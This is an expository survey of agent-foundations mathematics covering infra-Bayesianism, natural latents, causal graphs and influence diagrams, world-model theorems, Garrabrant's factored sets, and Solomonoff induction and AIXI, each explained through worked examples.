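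Kosoy said that this began as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found that they could replace infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event, because the minimum over an empty set is infinite. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, develops a finite version that counts losses instead of rewards. When an action contradicts the prediction, the total probability falls below 1, and the missing amount is the probability of a contradiction. In terms of rewards between 0 and 1, a measure with total weight m becomes an affine measure with scale m and offset 1 − m, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome.

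Another reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked whether this was just evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news. A reply in the comments said that it was for Newcomb's problem but not for counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $1 million, but only to an agent that would have paid after heads. Once the agent sees heads, paying looks like a pure loss, so evidential decision theory refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts the tails branch in its offset. Before rescaling, each branch is weighted by its probability of one half, so an agent that pays gains $500,000 from tails and loses $50 from heads, while one that refuses gets nothing from either.

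*Formalizing Newcombian problems* also describes a case where this method fails. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent finds the box empty and cannot prove the prediction wrong. Without that contradiction, the agent cannot rule out this worst case, so in the model even a committed one-boxer has to expect an empty box. The method works under a condition called pseudocausality, which excludes problems where a worse policy differs from an optimal one only in situations that never occur under the worse policy. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the condition holds again, and taking one box on seeing it full becomes optimal over enough rounds.

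### The older field of imprecise probability

Aryal and colleagues credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with helping to establish sets of distributions as representations of belief, and name Peter Walley's theory of lower previsions as a standard foundation for the field. A lower prevision is roughly the highest price someone is willing to pay for an uncertain payoff. If the prices are coherent in Walley's sense, they are the lower expectations of some credal set, so his theory uses prices to describe the same objects that the first half of this section describes as sets of distributions.

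Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in 1993, though they described beliefs through preferences between actions and did not use affine measures. Kosoy says she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she started, and she sees the connection to reinforcement learning as the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism.

A commenter on *Formalizing Newcombian problems* pointed out that infra-Bayesianism's weighted measures correspond one to one with the weighted probability measures of Joe Halpern and Samantha Leung. Halpern and Leung use them with a different decision rule, which minimises the worst weighted regret instead of maximising the worst expected reward. Someone replying on the same page defended the infra-Bayesian rule, arguing that minimising regret in Halpern and Leung's sense does not combine well with learning.

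## How do natural latents use random variables and information theory?

In Wentworth and Lorell's simplest case, Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of two observables, X1 and X2, but each explains the pair with their own latent variable. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so the guarantee has to cover every latent that would explain the pair.

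### Mediation and redundancy

A latent L explains the pair, or mediates, if the observables are independent given L:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) P(X2 | L)

The bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls, since someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another. But a latent can also mediate by containing far more information than necessary. A full record of every roll mediates, and so does X1 alone, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it.

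Redundancy limits how much a latent can contain. A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, which means that there are functions f1 and f2 with

L = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant latent is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which anyone can tell from one small patch. A latent with only one possible value is also redundant, but it explains nothing. A natural latent has to be both redundant and explanatory.

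Outside textbook cases the conditions hold only approximately, so the theory measures in bits how badly each one fails. The conditional entropy H(L | X1) is the average uncertainty remaining about L after seeing X1. The conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | L) is the average amount of information X1 and X2 still carry about each other given L. The theory has a deterministic and a stochastic version, which differ only in how they measure redundancy.

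| Condition | Deterministic error | Stochastic error |
|---|---|---|
| L mediates | I(X1; X2 \| L) | I(X1; X2 \| L) |
| X1 is enough to recover L | H(L \| X1) | I(L; X2 \| X1) |
| X2 is enough to recover L | H(L \| X2) | I(L; X1 \| X2) |

The deterministic version requires X1 to determine L. The stochastic version only requires that X2 give no further information about L once X1 is known, so L may contain noise that neither observable reveals. If Alice appends the result of an unrelated fair coin flip to her latent, its stochastic errors stay the same, but each deterministic redundancy error rises by one bit.

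This freedom causes trouble when Alice compares her latent with Bob's. Suppose the observables are the coin X and the noise bit N, and R is a fair coin independent of both. Bob can use R as his latent, since X and N are already independent. Alice can use R XOR X, which passes the stochastic redundancy test because on its own it looks like pure noise. But someone who knows R can combine it with Alice's latent to work out X, so Alice's latent carries information about the observables that Bob's lacks. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell excluded such cases by assuming that the two latents are independent given the observables. By September they had switched to the deterministic version, which doesn't need that assumption.

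A latent with small deterministic errors always has small stochastic errors. In the other direction, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gives a Lean-checked proof that if a good stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is larger by at most a constant factor.

### The agreement theorem

For any two latents L and M over the same observables,

H(M | L) ≤ I(X1; X2 | L) + H(M | X1) + H(M | X2)

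If L nearly mediates between X1 and X2, and each observable nearly determines M, then L nearly determines M. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that information can pass between X1 and X2 only through L, so anything that appears in full in both must have gone through L.

The proof needs only standard identities. Split the uncertainty about M given L into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

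H(M | L) = I(M; X1 | L) + H(M | L, X1)

Extra information never raises entropy on average, so the last term is at most H(M | X1). For the other term, adding X2 alongside M can only increase what the two reveal about X1:

I(M; X1 | L) ≤ I(M, X2; X1 | L) = I(X1; X2 | L) + I(M; X1 | L, X2)

The information X1 provides about M cannot exceed the uncertainty about M, so the final term is at most H(M | L, X2), which is at most H(M | X2). Adding the pieces gives the theorem.

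Let M be Alice's latent and L be Bob's. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, all three errors are zero, so hers is a function of his. Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural and may contain much that hers leaves out. If his is natural too, each latent determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept up to relabelling.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Bob might use X1 or X2 as his latent, because both mediate. For Alice's guarantee to hold in both cases, X1 and X2 must each determine her latent on their own, which is the redundancy condition. The converse assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, a latent with only one possible value would meet the guarantee trivially. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* reaches a similar result for a weaker guarantee, in which Alice's latent only has to be computable from Bob's plus independent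 noise. For this guarantee, the stochastic conditions are necessary and sufficient.

### Bayes nets as a notation for proofs

Wentworth and Lorell write most of their proofs as diagrams. A Bayes net is a graph that describes how a joint distribution factorises, with one factor for each variable given the variables that point to it. People normally use one to build a distribution. *Some rules for an algebra of Bayes nets* instead takes the distribution as given and uses diagrams to state its properties. For example, X1 ← L → X2 stands for the equation

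P(L, X1, X2) = P(L) P(X1 | L) P(X2 | L)

which is mediation again. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence from the actual distribution to the one the diagram describes, and for this diagram it equals I(X1; X2 | L).

These arrows have no causal meaning. In the coin-and-sensor world, X → Y and Y → X are both exactly true, although only one matches the direction of influence. A diagram may also contain unnecessary arrows, so independent variables satisfy every diagram.

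The notation has one unusual feature, which is that a variable may appear twice. The diagram M ← X1 → M states that M is independent of itself given X1, which can only be true if X1 determines M. Its error works out to H(M | X1). The proof of the agreement theorem then takes four lines, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows:

1. Start with X1 ← L → X2, at an error of I(X1; X2 | L).
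2. Hang a copy of M on X1 to get M ← X1 ← L → X2. This adds at most H(M | X1).
3. Hang another copy on X2 to get M ← X1 ← L → X2 → M. This adds at most H(M | X2).
4. Drop X1 and X2, leaving M ← L → M, whose error is H(M | L).

Steps 2 and 3 use what Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma. Their Frankenstein rule builds a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from any of several diagrams that already hold, provided that a single ordering of the variables fits all of those diagrams. The error of the new diagram is at most the sum of the old errors. The errors add this way because KL divergence splits into a sum with one term per variable. Many other measures of distance between distributions do not split this way, so a proof in this notation would not automatically carry over to them.

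### Two batches of die rolls

Suppose someone rolls a biased die 1000 times and then another 1000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias well. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore treats the bias, "to reasonable precision", as a natural latent. The qualification is needed because the bias is a real number with infinitely many digits. No finite batch determines them all, so the deterministic redundancy error of the exact bias is infinite. Rounding the bias avoids this, but the batches are then only approximately independent given the rounded value.

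For a coin, which is a two-sided die, two batches of 1000 flips of the same coin share about 3.9 bits of mutual information if every bias is equally likely beforehand.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Deterministic redundancy error per batch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 |
| Whether the bias exceeds 1/2 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Which tenth of the range contains the bias | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| The exact bias | 0 | Infinite |

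Wentworth and Lorell test their theorem on the same coin. M is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines M, and knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The exact bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

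*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates that the exact bias keeps a stochastic redundancy error of about half a bit however long the batches are. A second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance always reduces uncertainty about the bias by half a bit. The information that the batches share grows by about one bit each time their length quadruples. The bias is a good concept because its errors are small compared with the shared information it explains.

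The same post finds that when two normally distributed variables are very strongly correlated but not identical, no latent can bring its mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors all below about a fifth of a bit. If the variables are identical, either one can serve as the latent. The post speculates that this limit is part of the reason minds represent information with discrete symbols.

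### The coin and the sensor

If the observables are two discrete variables, a coin X and a sensor reading Y, then X itself can serve as the latent. It mediates perfectly between the two and is recoverable from the coin, so its only error is H(X | Y), the uncertainty about the coin after seeing the sensor reading. A constant latent is recoverable from either observable, so its only error is I(X; Y), the dependence between them that it leaves unexplained.

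| Noise rate | Error with a constant as latent (bits) | Error with X as latent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.805 | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 0.456 | 0.425 |

"What the coin shows" is a good shared concept for the coin and the sensor at 1% noise, but at the usual 10% it is hardly better than no concept at all. The example also shows that the theorem's bound can't be tightened in general, because when Bob uses Y as his latent and Alice uses X, the bound and H(X | Y) are both exactly 0.425 bits.

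There is no exact natural latent at either noise rate above zero. All four combinations of coin and reading can occur, so if f(X) always equals g(Y), then f(1) and f(0) must both equal g(1), and the function is constant. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects this with older information theory. In 1973, Gács and Körner measured the most information that two observers could each extract with certainty from their own variable. In 1975, Wyner measured the least information that a latent must contain in order to mediate. For a fair coin and a sensor with 10% noise, the Gács-Körner measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal, and almost any noise makes them differ, so the theory's practical value depends on its approximate theorems.

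### What Alice and Bob must already share

Those theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same program, gives a counterexample. A channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure that the hardware is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty. Each latent's errors are below a billionth of a bit.

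Readers of the post questioned whether this is a defect. Fifty bits is small only in comparison with a million, and Alice and Bob expect very different things from the channel. One reader argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change people's concepts, as when a single clever experiment settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for the working channel and the broken one, and weigh them against each other. Still, a person and a more capable AI will rarely make identical predictions, so the theorem must be extended to cover them. The post partly does this by bounding the mismatch for latents that a researcher constructs by resampling each observable given all the others, but the bound weakens as the number of observables grows.

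Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same observables. In the die example, a batch of 1000 rolls nearly determines the bias, but a single roll gives very little information about it. If they treat every roll as a separate observable, the bias fails the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables into large chunks, which usually gives much better error bounds.

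The mediation condition is also hard to satisfy. Siblings resemble each other more than strangers do, so the concept "human" would have to include information about every family and subgroup to account for all the dependence between people, which is more than the word means. Wentworth and Lorell advise agents who want to communicate to look for parts of the world where natural latents do exist and attach words to those. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how many of the concepts people care about correspond to natural latents.

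These assumptions also limit the claim that the natural latent conditions are the most general ones that guarantee translation. Wentworth and Lorell qualify it with "absent further constraints", and the converse relies on Bob being allowed to use raw observations as his concept. If real minds compress what they see, weaker conditions on Alice's latent might be enough to guarantee translation. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists, so Alice and Bob would still have to discover which of their words refer to which latents.

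## How do factored sets, causal graphs and influence diagrams each describe cause and effect?

The arrows in Judea Pearl's causal graphs describe what would happen if someone interfered with one of the variables, which the arrows in Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams do not. Causal influence diagrams add an agent to a causal graph. Garrabrant's factored sets have no arrows, and he derives the order of events by looking at which variables share sources of randomness.

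### Causal graphs

A causal graph first has to fit the probabilities. It satisfies the Markov condition if the joint distribution is a product with one term per variable, conditional on that variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it):

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

Pearl's criterion of d-separation gives the independences that follow from this product. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of its arrows, and let Z be the set of variables that an observer knows. Z blocks the path if either of these holds:

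- the path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, and B is in Z
- the path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor any descendant of B is in Z

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition. When two sensors measure the same coin, the coin and the two readings form a fork, Y ← X → Y′, so the readings are dependent but become independent given the coin. Each reading is also a collider, X → Y ← N, because the coin and the noise bit both affect it. The coin and the noise bit start out independent, and seeing the reading makes them dependent.

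Faithfulness is the converse requirement, that every independence in the distribution comes from a d-separation. Coincidences in the probabilities can violate it. In X → Y ← N, the reading Y and the noise bit N are not d-separated, and with the 0.7 coin they share about 0.04 bits of mutual information. With a fair coin, the sensor reads 1 with probability 1/2 whether or not it errs, so Y and N are independent even though they are not d-separated.

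An intervention, written do(Y = 1), forces a variable to take a given value. It deletes that variable's term from the product and leaves the others alone. In the graph X → Y, forcing the sensor's reading therefore leaves the coin's probabilities unchanged. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example that seeing smoke is evidence of fire but switching on a smoke machine is not. For the coin and the sensor, X → Y and Y → X both satisfy the Markov condition and faithfulness, so d-separation cannot be used to choose between them.

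### Influence diagrams and incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with decision and utility nodes. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides. In the guessing game, the sensor reading Y depends on X and N (X → Y ← N), the agent sees Y before it guesses (Y → guess), and the score depends on X and the guess (X → score ← guess).

Everitt and colleagues study four kinds of incentive in diagrams with a single decision. They define the ones that involve counterfactuals using structural causal models, in which every variable is a function of its parents and its own independent noise. The sensor already has this form. Here are the four questions for the noise bit.

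| Concept | Question | Answer for the noise bit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent gain by seeing it before deciding? | Yes, it would win every time instead of 90% of the time |
| Response incentive | Would every optimal policy sometimes decide differently if someone changed it? | Yes, an error flips the reading and so the guess |
| Value of control | Would the agent gain by setting it? | Yes, it would prevent errors |
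| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent's decision affect its utility by way of this variable? | No, the guess has no effect on the noise |

Each concept has a graphical test. To test for value of information, one adds an arrow from the variable to the decision, then checks whether the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate the variable from the utility. If they do, observing the variable has no value. The noise bit N is not d-separated from the score because the agent observes the collider Y, which opens the path N → Y ← X → score. Without the sensor, the agent would have no use for the noise bit.

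Everitt and colleagues proved that their tests are sound and complete. Designers can therefore use a correct diagram to exclude an incentive, whatever the probabilities are. They cannot use it to confirm one, because an incentive that the diagram allows exists for some probabilities but perhaps not the real ones. If the coin always showed heads, for example, the sensor would be worthless, but the diagram would be the same.

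In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences grades. Race is not an input to the predictor, but the diagram still allows a response incentive on it because an accurate predictor uses the school. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive. Gender is an input, but there is no incentive to respond to it because it gives no information about grades in this example.

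The designers of the recommender system worry about instrumental control. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains this as the question of whether the agent's influence on a variable would matter apart from the decision's other effects. Everitt and colleagues imagine the recommender showing a user a default post after a different post has shaped the user's opinions. If the user's clicks change, the recommender can affect clicks through opinion alone.

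Researchers have since applied these diagrams to other problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with first combining Pearl's account of causation with game theory, and later work has produced "structural causal games" for several agents.

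### What an agent's choices reveal

The incentive results start from a diagram that the researcher draws, whereas a newer group of theorems concerns what the agent itself must know. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that must cope with interventions on its environment. An intervention may fix a variable, flip it or hide it from the agent, and a researcher may also mix several interventions at random. The agent knows which mixture is in force and responds with a policy. The researcher knows the agent's utility function but otherwise observes only its policies.

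The guessing game illustrates the method. A researcher hides the sensor and, with probability α, forces the coin to show tails. Heads then has probability 0.7(1 − α), so an optimal agent stops guessing heads when α passes 2/7. If the researcher sees the agent switch at that point, they can divide 0.5 by 1 − α to recover 0.7, the original probability of heads.

We can also infer the direction of causation from switch points. Suppose the agent sees a reading of 1, and tails is again forced with probability α. In the original world, forced tails rarely produce a reading of 1, so the agent should keep guessing heads until α reaches 6/7. In the backward world, where the coin copies the reading, forcing the coin doesn't affect the reading, and the agent should switch to tails when α reaches 10/21. The agent could not have worked out where to switch from data on X and Y alone.

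Richens and Everitt proved that for almost all diagrams, optimal policies under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

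Their theorem assumes that the decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the utility, which rules out most planning. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequential problems where decisions do change those parts.

*General agents contain world models* covers planning in another way, by keeping the environment fixed and varying the goal. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. The researcher offers the agent two goals and lets its first action commit it to one of them. Under one goal, a must lead to s′ at most k times in the next n attempts, and under the other, more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so the value of k at which it changes its mind gives an estimate of p. If the agent always achieves at least a fraction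 1 − δ of the best possible success rate on goals with up to n steps, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.045. It shrinks as n grows, even for an agent that usually fails. An agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state provides no information about p. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

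The original proof required a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, although an agent that randomises must achieve more than half the best possible success rate. It also reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires low regret only on average. That is enough to recover the effects of actions, but not counterfactuals (what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion), because those depend on how the noise behaves.

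Levine notes that in the causal version of these theorems, an agent's behaviour determines a world model, but the theorem doesn't show how the agent represents that model internally, or whether it does. An enormous lookup table of good policies would qualify, so the common summary that capable agents have world models can mislead. The causal version also needs unlimited exact queries, and Levine lists the number of experiments that would suffice in practice as an open problem. A researcher also can't recover an agent's goal and its model together without further assumptions, because many pairs produce the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent, and derives bounds on how well anyone can use its past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new environment.

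### Garrabrant's objection

In all of this work, someone has already divided the world into variables or states. Levine asks whose variables a recovered model would use, and whether they would match ours. Garrabrant makes a similar complaint about Pearl in his MIRI talk, where he calls it "cheating" to start from given variables. But Pearl could not simply treat every partition as a variable, because causal graphs work badly when some variables are functions of others.

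Garrabrant and colleagues use an average to prove that some sets of variables have no causal graph that is both Markov and faithful. For example, let E be the energies of all the particles in a gas, T the gas's temperature, which is a function of E, and M a noisy thermometer reading. Given T, E provides no further information about M. Given E, T provides none either, because E determines T. In a faithful graph, T would therefore d-separate E from M, and E would d-separate T from M. Together, these imply that M is d-separated from E and T jointly. If the graph were also Markov, the thermometer reading would be independent of the gas's energies and temperature, which it is not. The natural graph, E → T → M, does not represent the independence of T and M given E.

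Garrabrant and colleagues argue that this problem will arise in any treatment of several levels of description, because higher-level facts are usually functions of lower-level ones.

### Histories in place of arrows

Garrabrant defines two relations by comparing factor histories, the smallest sets of factors that determine each variable:

- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories are disjoint.
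- One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also contains something more.

With X and N as the factors, the coin's history is {X}, the noise bit's is {N}, and the reading's is {X, N}. So the coin and the noise bit are orthogonal, and both are strictly before the reading. Garrabrant compares a history to an event's past light cone in physics. If one event can influence another, the first event's cone lies inside the second's.

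Conditioning needs a more careful definition. The history of X given an event E is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

1. Among the outcomes in E, the factors in H determine X.
2. E does not link H to the other factors. If one outcome in E supplies the values for H and another supplies the values for the rest, the combined outcome is also in E.

Let E be the event that the sensor reads 1. It contains two outcomes, heads without an error and tails with one. The factor X alone determines the coin, but {X} fails the second condition, because heads and an error each occur in E but never together. The coin and the noise bit therefore both have the history {X, N} given E. Two variables are orthogonal given a third if their histories are disjoint given each value of the third, so the coin and the noise bit are not orthogonal given the reading. Pearl's rule for colliders gives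 the same answer.

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects these definitions to probability. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x, z) P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) P(z)

for all values x, y and z and for every distribution in which the factors are independent. Orthogonality is thus the kind of independence that does not rely on particular probabilities.

### Inferring that the coin comes first

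Garrabrant wants to infer the order of events from data, as well as read it from a factorization. He allows the true factored set to contain unobserved details, and he accepts "X is before Y" only if it holds in every factored set that fits the known facts about orthogonality.

In the coin world, X and N are independent, so suppose that they are orthogonal. Write H(X) for the history of X. The proof has four steps:

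1. H(X) and H(N) are disjoint, and H(N) is not empty because errors sometimes happen.
2. The reading and the noise bit together determine the coin, so H(X) is contained in the union of H(Y) and H(N).
3. Since H(X) shares nothing with H(N), it must be contained in H(Y). The coin is before the reading.
4. If H(X) and H(Y) were equal, H(N) would be contained in them, because the coin and the reading determine the noise bit. But H(N) is disjoint from H(X) and not empty, so they cannot be equal, and the coin is strictly before the reading.

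A graph on X and Y alone cannot give this result. Pearl's method could find it if someone supplied N as a third variable. X and N are independent of each other, but each is statistically dependent on Y, and if there are no hidden common causes, the only faithful graph with that pattern is X → Y ← N. Garrabrant's method has an advantage here because it already treats every partition as a variable, so nobody has to think of N.

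The inference fails if the coin is fair, because Y and N are then independent too, and the same proof with X and Y swapped puts the reading strictly before the coin. Both orders cannot hold, so no factored set fits both independences. One of the independences must be a coincidence, but the probabilities do not show which. With the 0.7 coin, the opposite order is ruled out because Y and N share 0.04 bits of information, but with a 0.51 coin they would share only about 0.0001 bits.

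The method also relies on its own version of faithfulness, because it treats the independence of X and N as a fact about structure. In the backward world, the reading comes first but the probabilities are the same, so the method would wrongly put the coin first. That world requires a coincidence, because the coin must show heads with probability exactly 0.63/0.66 after a reading of 1 and 0.07/0.34 after a reading of 0, and almost any change to one of these numbers would make X and N dependent. Ruling out such a coincidence is reasonable when nobody has tuned the numbers, but it is still an assumption.

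Garrabrant thinks the inference is about concepts as well as time. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. One could also describe it by its number and whether it is "grue", defined as the XOR of number and colour. If the probabilities are not evenly balanced, the method puts colour before grueness, so colour is, in a formal sense, the more basic concept.

### Factored space models

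Garrabrant and colleagues' factored space models express these ideas in terms of random variables, with orthogonality becoming "structural independence" and the order becoming "structural time". Their main theorem restates the fundamental theorem, with a more elegant proof by Matthias Mayer, and they call its two directions soundness and completeness. Soundness means that structurally independent variables are independent in every distribution that factorises over the space, and completeness is the converse. They also prove a stronger form of completeness, in which variables are structurally independent if they are independent throughout some open region of those distributions, however small. So if variables are independent only by coincidence, some arbitrarily small change to the factors' probabilities will make them dependent.

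Any causal graph can be converted into a factored space by creating, for each variable, one factor for every combination of values its parents can take. The graph X → Y, where X is the coin and Y is the reading, becomes three factors: the coin, the reading if the coin shows heads, and the reading if it shows tails. Statisticians call the last two potential outcomes. The factors' probabilities of being 1 are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for the graph's own variables, d-separation corresponds to structural independence, and being an ancestor of a variable corresponds to being strictly before it. The classical theorem about d-separation follows from their result.

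The new space also contains variables that the graph lacks, such as X XOR Y, which is the noise bit. The noise bit's history consists of all three factors, so it is not orthogonal to the coin. The graph X → Y allows the sensor to err more often after heads than after tails, but the space with only the factors X and N does not.

Factored spaces are also strictly more expressive than graphs, because they can exactly capture the independences of every distribution that a graph can, and of some that no graph can. Mayer has since extended the fundamental theorem from finite sets to measurable spaces, so a factor can be a continuous quantity such as a voltage. The extension still requires a finite number of factors, so it doesn't cover continuous time.

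Causal abstraction, a separate line of research, gives each level of description its own causal model and studies the transformations between the models. A gas would have one model for particles and another for temperature and pressure. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this division exists because a single faithful graph cannot hold both levels. A factored space can hold both, so one test of independence works within and between levels. Researchers have already used causal abstraction to interpret neural networks, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues express interest in interpreting them but do not develop the idea.

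### Interventions and practical use

The definition of a factored set includes no equivalent of Pearl's do(Y = 1). With only the factors X and N, one could make the sensor read 1 by changing either the coin or the noise, and these changes have different consequences. Garrabrant's answer is that a variable can be changed cleanly only when it carries all the information in its history, which is true of the coin but not of the reading. He thinks this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others ill-defined. For example, "if the sensor had read 1" leaves open what else would have been different.

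But an engineer can solder a wire so that the sensor always reads 1, without affecting the coin. A researcher can represent this in the three-factor space by setting both of the sensor's factors to 1 and leaving the coin's unchanged. The same method works for any space built from a causal graph, because the graph specifies which factors belong to each variable. Someone who starts from a bare set of outcomes has to get that information elsewhere, so a researcher using factored sets still needs much of what Pearl assumes to model interventions.

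Factored sets are also hard to use for inference from data. The set of 16 outcomes for just four yes-or-no variables has about 182 billion factorizations, and the true factored set may include details that nobody observes. Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can always decide if one variable must come before another. Because Pearl's method makes stronger assumptions, it can sometimes find an order that Garrabrant's cannot. Factored sets define only "before", with no separate notion of a direct cause. One reader of Mayer's proof suggested that he name a concrete problem that the more general theorem makes solvable.

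Garrabrant says he is more excited about using factored sets to model situations that people now draw with arrows, especially an agent that is part of its world, than about using them for inference. For instance, an agent's rough forecast of the future could be a coarse version of the future itself. In a causal graph, the future then seems to come both before the decision, as a forecast, and after it, as a result. A factored set can treat the forecast as a separate variable that is a function of the future, and can place the forecast before the decision and the full future after it. Garrabrant presents this as a research direction and does not give a theorem.

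## Which ideas from algorithmic information theory do the programs share?

Algorithmic information theory measures the length of descriptions and uses it to determine what an agent should expect. Universal AI theory is based on this idea, and infra-Bayesianism and natural latents use parts of it. A factored set, however, treats every partition as a variable, regardless of how long its description would be.

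### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. A million flips of the 0.7 coin almost always have a complexity of about 881,000 bits, which is a million times the coin's entropy. Unlike entropy, which is defined for a distribution, Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string, without specifying what other strings might have occurred.

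The number depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the same for every x. To prove it, write an interpreter for V in the language U and put it in front of the shortest V program for x. This gives a U program for x that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant.

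No algorithm computes K. One can run every program in parallel and keep track of the shortest that has printed x so far. But some programs never halt, and as the lecture slides *Universal Learning* explain, nobody can tell how close the shortest length found is to K(x).

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using program length to set prior probabilities. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Here is a toy example with three hypotheses and invented program lengths.

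| Hypothesis | Length (bits) | Prior weight | Weight after eight 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 512/4096 |
| Fair coin flips | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4096 |
| Eight 1s, then always 0 | 10 | 1/1024 | 4/4096 |

After eight 1s, the learner expects another 1 with probability 512.5/517, or about 0.991. The third hypothesis fits the data as well as the first and has less weight only because its program is longer. The full prior includes every program, not just the shortest one for each prediction, because several fairly short programs that make the same prediction should together count for more than one such program.

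Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof of why such a mixture predicts well. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. A mixture ξ that gives weight w to a predictor μ always satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x)

because the other terms of the mixture cannot be negative. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most −log₂ w. If w is 2^−ℓ, that is ℓ bits, on any sequence and however long the sequence runs.

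This would be an excellent predictor, but it can't be computed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can do as well as every other computable predictor. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which it gives probability 1/2 or less. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit on every step. But the sequence is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly.

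Solomonoff tried to get around this by admitting programs that may stop producing output, an approach Leonid Levin later made rigorous. No algorithm can filter these programs out, so the mixture has to include them, and its probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1. Including them lets an algorithm approximate the mixture from below, with estimates that never decrease. Sterkenburg argues that a generalised version of Putnam's argument defeats this attempt too.

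### AIXI and the infra-Bayesian complaint

AIXI extends the prior from prediction to action. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and produce its observations and rewards. It combines them as

ξ = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν

where ν ranges over these environments, and then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under ξ.

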